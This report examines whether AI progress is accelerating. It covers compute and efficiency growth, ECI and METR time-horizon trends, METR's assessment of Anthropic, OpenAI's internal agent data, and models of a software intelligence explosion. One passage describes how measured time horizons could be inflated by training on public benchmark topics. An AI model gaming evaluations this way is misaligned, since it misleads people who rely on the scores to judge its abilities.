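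Cunningham and colleagues use a simple model to show the extreme case. Let A be the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. The usual assumption is that capability equals A × T. In the extreme case, capability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T. If A is 100 and T is 10, doubling A doubles capability under the usual assumption but adds nothing in the extreme case, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. Doubling T in the extreme case quadruples capability, because both factors double.

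They also give a reason why a slowdown might be milder than this suggests. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected more compute every year. With a fixed amount, they would have reason to look for methods that get more out of small training runs. The past record can't show how many such methods exist. The LessWrong commenters disagree about this too, with some inferring that progress without more compute would be slow and another replying that a third change as large as the first two could make any forecast wrong. The question bears on whether automated research could speed up progress without more chips.

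Scale-dependent gains also favour large developers. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that methods may have improved only about 20-fold over a decade for models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than hardware did. Small developers may also overlook good ideas, because a method that is valuable at scale can look unremarkable in a small test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how its developer addresses this by testing every proposed change to pretraining on a series of increasingly large models and tracking how the compute saving changes with size.

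Some of the evidence is more favourable to small developers, however. Mertens and colleagues found the largest technical gains below the frontier, where the compute needed to reach modest benchmark scores fell by a factor of up to 8,000. Their models could benefit from better data and distillation, which the LSTM experiments leave out. A small developer may therefore gain little from a new architecture but a great deal from training on text generated by a larger company's model.

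If efficiency gains depend on scale, a government limit on the size of training runs would stay effective for longer, because developers could not rely on a steady 3× yearly gain to get around it. Forethought adds that governments would find it harder to hold back algorithms while letting compute grow, because a method with a hundredfold advantage is difficult to miss.

If data is the main cause, progress depends less directly on larger training runs. Ho thinks data better explains why models improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. But most of the collections Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, and filtering a fixed stock of text can bring only limited gains. Further gains would have to come from new material, which costs money to collect, or from synthetic data, which takes compute to generate.

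## Is progress accelerating, and what explains it?

Progress is accelerating only if its growth rate is rising, which would appear as an upward bend on a logarithmic scale. Training compute has grown 5× a year since 2020, a fast but constant rate. Evidence of acceleration comes from two measures of AI ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizons, and from data on how Anthropic and OpenAI use AI in their own research.

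### ECI scores and time horizons

According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year. For scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Comparing 14 with 6 probably overstates the change, because developers now put most of their effort into reasoning models. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI tracked only the record score and found that it began rising 90% faster in April 2024.

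The pace may have picked up again. Globaia's dashboard of AI trends gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 in November 2026, about 20 points above Google's Gemini 3 Pro a year earlier. But the margin of error for Gemini 3 Pro alone ran from 151.5 to 158.4, and Epoch AI recalculates old scores as new results arrive. One strong release at the end of a period can also make the whole year look unusual.

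METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures AI ability in human working time. METR pays skilled contractors to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve crosses 50%.

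GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, but it didn't have an even chance on every task of about that length. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The contractors start with no knowledge of the project, so an experienced employee would usually finish sooner.

In November 2026, METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing 10× a year. That is only about 18% faster than the trend from 2023 to April 2026, which Globaia gives as a doubling every 129 days. METR had introduced new, harder tasks in the meantime, which could explain a difference of that size. Epoch AI's earlier analysis found a larger change in October 2024, when growth in time horizons sped up by 40%.

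The two measures largely record the same trend. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. Fourteen points a year would mean 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days.

### Testing for a change of slope

A flexible curve can always match past data at least as closely as a straight line, so a good fit proves little. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) instead compared how well eight types of curve predicted later data, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, tested its predictions for the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the test. It also checked whether leaving out any one observation would change which curve predicted best.

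A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, was the best predictor on three of four measures (the ECI, time horizons and an index of mathematics tests). Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep bending upwards predicted almost as well, so the data support a speed-up around 2024 but can't show whether progress then settled at a new constant rate or kept accelerating.

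The fourth measure was WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools. A single straight line fit the scores best, indicating no acceleration. This may be because developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such tasks. But WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes acceleration hard to detect.

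Several things could make a line bend without any change in the underlying pace.

The ECI has no natural unit, so a 10-point gain at the top of the scale equals a 10-point gain at the bottom only because Epoch AI's statistical model defines the scale that way. Estimates of progress also depend on the choice of tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the estimated horizons of all 14 models it re-tested changed somewhat. Even with the added tasks, estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which spans almost four doublings, or more than a year of progress at the current rate.

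**Benchmark targeting.** During 2025, the best models had horizons of one to four hours, and METR's original suite had only 14 tasks of that length. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the topics of all 14 were public, so a developer could lengthen its model's measured horizon by training on a few subjects, perhaps without meaning to. The measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration also consist mostly of programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because software can check the answers. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have accelerated as much.

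Reasoning models score higher partly because they write more for each task. The gain in ability is real, but on some tests a large part of it comes from using more inference compute per answer.

A developer that releases models more often sets more records, which can look like faster progress. Epoch AI corrected for this by drawing a line between successive records and comparing daily values. That correction doesn't remove the effect of shorter delays before release. If a company cuts the time it holds models back from six months to one month over the course of a year, the public sees 17 months of progress in 12.

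None of these seems to explain all of the 2024 acceleration, though targeting and extra inference probably made it larger. The acceleration appeared on several measures, and Epoch AI's conclusions held up across four ways of preparing the data.

### Growth accounting

Because effective compute is the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, each one's share of the growth comes from logarithms:

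share from compute = ln(growth in compute) ÷ [ln(growth in compute) + ln(gain in efficiency)]

With compute growing 5× a year, the split depends on which estimate of efficiency is right:

| Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Share from compute | Share from methods and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 15× | 59% | 41% |
| 6× | 30× | 47% | 53% |
| 10× | 50× | 41% | 59% |
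| 60× | 300× | 28% | 72% |

If some methods work better at larger scale, part of the last column depends on compute as well.

Compute and efficiency don't make progress accelerate if they grow at a constant rate. If ability rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, a 15-fold increase every year adds the same number of points each time. For progress to accelerate, an input has to start growing faster, developers have to find a new input, or ability has to become more responsive to existing inputs.

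Faster growth in compute and efficiency is unlikely to explain why the ECI began rising faster in 2024. Suppose effective compute was growing 15× a year, from 5× growth in compute and 3× gains in efficiency, when the ECI was rising by 6 points a year. If the relationship between effective compute and the ECI stayed the same, a rise of 14 points a year would require effective compute to grow by 15^(14/6), or about 550× a year. Compute growth stayed at about 5×, so efficiency gains would have had to jump from 3× to about 110× a year, well above most estimates.

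A new input would better explain the acceleration. Within a few months, developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning and trained models to reason at length before answering. Both started from a low base, so they could grow very quickly for a while. Epoch AI notes that these changes came too close together to separate their effects. The timing is also imprecise, since Epoch AI's estimated break in the ECI came five months before the first reasoning models.

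If training runs reach their practical maximum length and compute growth falls to 3.6× a year, the same arithmetic gives effective compute growth of 10.8× a year instead of 15×, and ability would rise about 12% more slowly. Methods would have to improve 4.2× a year instead of 3× to make up the difference.

### Why prices and model sizes are weak evidence

Falling token prices mostly show how quickly suppliers can reproduce an existing ability, so they are not good evidence that progress is accelerating. If nobody improved on the best model for a year, token prices for that level of ability would still fall, because developers could distil the model, run it on better chips and accept lower profits.

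Only a change in the rate of price decline would suggest acceleration, not a steady fall of 13× a year, and the estimates are too uncertain to show such a change. Prices also fall fastest when an ability is new, so a sample with more recent abilities would show faster declines even if nothing else had changed. Zhu's index of ability-adjusted prices hardly moved from January to July 2026, when Anthropic's models may have been improving twice as fast as before.

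Model size is no better a guide to progress. Leading models seem to have shrunk after GPT-4 and then grown again, while ECI scores rose throughout.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence for a second acceleration comes from inside one company, Anthropic. METR staff examined its internal data between August 12 and October 29, 2026, for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and efficiency, staff surveys and measures of code output, and conducted about 15 interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes the main findings at length.

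METR fitted two straight lines to the scores of Anthropic's models on AECI, the company's own version of the ECI. According to Globaia, the scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2× | 1.3× to 3× |
| Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9× | 1.5× to 2.8× (95% interval) |
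| Anthropic's earlier figure, from the documentation for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7× | Not given |
| AECI with other developers' models included | 1.4× | Not given |

METR's estimate is higher than Anthropic's mainly because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them finished training between July and October 2026. Such comparisons depend on which date is used for each model, because a model appears earlier if it is plotted at the end of training rather than at release.

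METR offers two interpretations of the lower figure, 1.4×. If Anthropic was behind its competitors in 2025, some of its acceleration was catching up, and 1.4× is closer to the pace of the field. But if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, their old scores were too high and 1.4× is too low.

METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If so, a return to the normal pace would look like acceleration.

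#### What caused it?

In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez says METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in October 2026. METR's best guess is that about 80% of it came from Anthropic's use of AI in research. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR doesn't think they can explain why it lasted.

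The timing supports the view that the acceleration began mainly with other causes and that AI gradually became more important. Anthropic divides the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task and rates how much of each Claude does. Claude had been assisting with most of this work since at least August 2025, but it led only 1% in March 2026, five months after the scores began to rise faster. By August 2026 it led 26%, though people still approved the results and no part was fully automated. METR also thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025.

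Staff who used the best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them quickly and one person's speedup is not the same as the company's. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, estimated productivity from code output instead. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If each line was as useful as before, Kwa's models all imply that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and the argument depends heavily on the assumption about code quality.

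If compute supplied 59% of earlier growth and its contribution didn't change, doubling the pace of progress would require methods and data to contribute about 3.5 times as much as before. Yearly efficiency gains would have to rise from 3× to 45×. That is possible, but such a large increase makes it more likely that extra inference, better results from reinforcement learning or benchmark targeting accounts for part of the acceleration.

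Economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam describes, find that more spending and other inputs explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. This doesn't directly contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in training compute, because a company can also spend more on experiments, staff and data.

Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that revealing the causes would help other developers speed up. He agreed that AI was accelerating the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

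### What agents can do at OpenAI

OpenAI's figures show a smaller increase in pace, 17% rather than a doubling. Its internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's 14 for the whole field, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, estimates how often agents completed research tasks without help:

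| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A rough curve through these figures, of the kind METR uses, suggests that agents succeeded half the time on tasks about 50 minutes long in March and 2.2 hours long in October, a doubling about every five months. The task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes. These estimates are crude because there are only two data points for each month and both 80% figures fall outside the measured range.

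They do agree with those of Naam, who puts the 80% length at 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Naam calculates that extrapolating from benchmarks gives lengths 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap comes from the people used for comparison, since METR's contractors don't know the project and company researchers do. Everyday work is also messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. A company that relies on an agent for unattended work needs it to succeed far more than half the time, so the slow growth of the 80% length matters for automation.

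The success rates may not reflect better models alone. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that researchers may also have changed which tasks they give the agents. In October, success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models.

Researchers still credit people with most of the central ideas. Everyone OpenAI asked about GPT-6 Astra named only human ideas as central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights.

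In October 2026, Epoch AI judged that AI could not yet automate AI research. In June, Denain, Kwon and Ho of Epoch AI had divided the work of a leading laboratory into 62 tasks. According to Globaia's summary of their ratings, AI typically leads in writing code, generating training data and launching runs, but people still choose what to work on, allocate compute and decide what to release. This is consistent with METR's finding, because METR attributed the faster pace to AI helping people and also concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

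AI can speed up research only so much while people still have to do some of the work. If AI did 80% of a researcher's work instantly, the other 20% would still take as long as before, so the researcher could work at most five times as fast. OpenAI's earlier report *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) similarly predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

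### Could efficiency gains feed on themselves?

If AI could do all the work of AI research, better methods would produce better AI systems, which would find still better methods. Forethought and others call the possible result a software intelligence explosion because it would not require more chips.

Whether the loop speeds up depends on a returns parameter, r, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Later discoveries usually take more effort than earlier ones, and r measures how quickly they become harder.

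Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and every doubling of efficiency doubles the amount of research it can do. Each further doubling of efficiency then requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one, but the AI workforce does twice as much per month. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take:

| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
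| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |

Above the threshold of 1, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last. Below it, discoveries get harder faster than the researchers improve, and progress slows even though AI does all the research. At exactly 1, efficiency grows at a steady rate.

Past data don't clearly show which side of the threshold r is on. When research effort grows steadily, r is the logarithm of the yearly efficiency gain divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth in effort. If effort has grown 2.5× a year, a yearly efficiency gain of 3× would imply an r of 1.2, and 10× would imply 2.5, but the 1.57× that Patel and Han measured in small models would imply only 0.5. Research effort is also hard to measure because it includes experiments as well as people. And r may fall over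 time as researchers use up the easier discoveries.

#### The limits of dividing work and running experiments

The table assumes that twice as much AI labour produces twice as much research. Let s be the percentage by which research effort rises when AI labour rises by 1%. The condition for acceleration then becomes:

r × s > 1

Both main objections to an explosion amount to an s well below 1.

One objection is that work is hard to divide. Many AI researchers working at once may repeat each other's experiments, and some steps have to wait for the results of others. If s is 0.5, ten times as many researchers get only about three times as much done, and r has to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. The usual estimates of r come from human research teams, which also had coordination problems, so they already include some of this loss. But a laboratory's human staff might double in a year or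 two, while the number of AI agents could grow a hundredfold, which could make the loss much worse.

AI systems doing research can get around this in ways that people can't. A faster model finishes each step sooner, so there is less need to divide the work. A more capable model may choose better experiments, which helps more than adding another average researcher. Copies of one model also start with the same knowledge and need no separate training.

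The compute objection is harder to answer. Researchers learn which methods work by training models, so extra ideas are of little use without enough chips to test them. Experiments already use most of OpenAI's research compute. Suppose research effort depends equally on AI labour and on compute for experiments, so that doubling one of them alone raises it by 41%. With a fixed stock of chips, s is again 0.5. If the two can't replace each other at all, s falls to zero once every chip is in use, and additional AI researchers add nothing.

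Supporters of the explosion argument reply that compute and labour can largely replace each other. Good researchers design smaller experiments, stop failing runs early and find bugs before they waste a week of chip time. Better methods also let the same chips train more models of a given ability. This second point is weaker if a method's value appears only at large scale, because a test that needs 10²⁴ FLOP to be informative still needs that much after efficiency has doubled.

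When OpenAI staff were asked how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30%. A separate question asked how much of their team's staff they would give up, and the median was 40%. The respondents therefore seem to think agents can make up for a moderate loss of compute, but nobody has tested whether agents could make up for a large one.

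Growth in agent use has not yet brought a matching rise in measured ability. By October, OpenAI's agents were working the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, 11 times as much as in May. The company's ECI trend of 16.4 points a year is only modestly above the field's. Much of the October work will affect models that OpenAI has not released, and its available compute also grew, so this comparison can't give a value for s. But it suggests that agent hours are a poor measure of research progress.

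METR saw no significant bottleneck in methods, compute or data that would stop further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and Anthropic removed much of the analysis from the public version.

#### One jump or a continuing loop

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, fed METR's findings into its model on November 10. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the change on a log scale, AI alone has multiplied the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.7. All six of the group's authors now expect that in 2027 AI will match the best human researchers at an AI company and do all of the company's coding. Three months earlier, even the author who expected the fastest progress had given such a pace less than a 4% chance.

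The forecast assumes that the acceleration is a loop in which each gain speeds up the next, but Globaia notes that a single jump fits the same data. If Anthropic's pace jumped once and then holds, progress in 2027 will equal about two years at the old rate, whereas the group's model gives four to five years if there is a loop. Writers at the publication Scheme consider a third case, in which one unusually large training run caused the jump and AI's contribution is only 1.2× to 1.5×. They would then expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, around 2030 instead of 2027.

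Further scores from Anthropic's models could help distinguish these cases. After a single lasting jump, Anthropic's index would keep rising by about 29 points a year. A loop would increase the yearly gain, unless compute or the remaining human work limited it. If the effect came only from one large run, it would fade.
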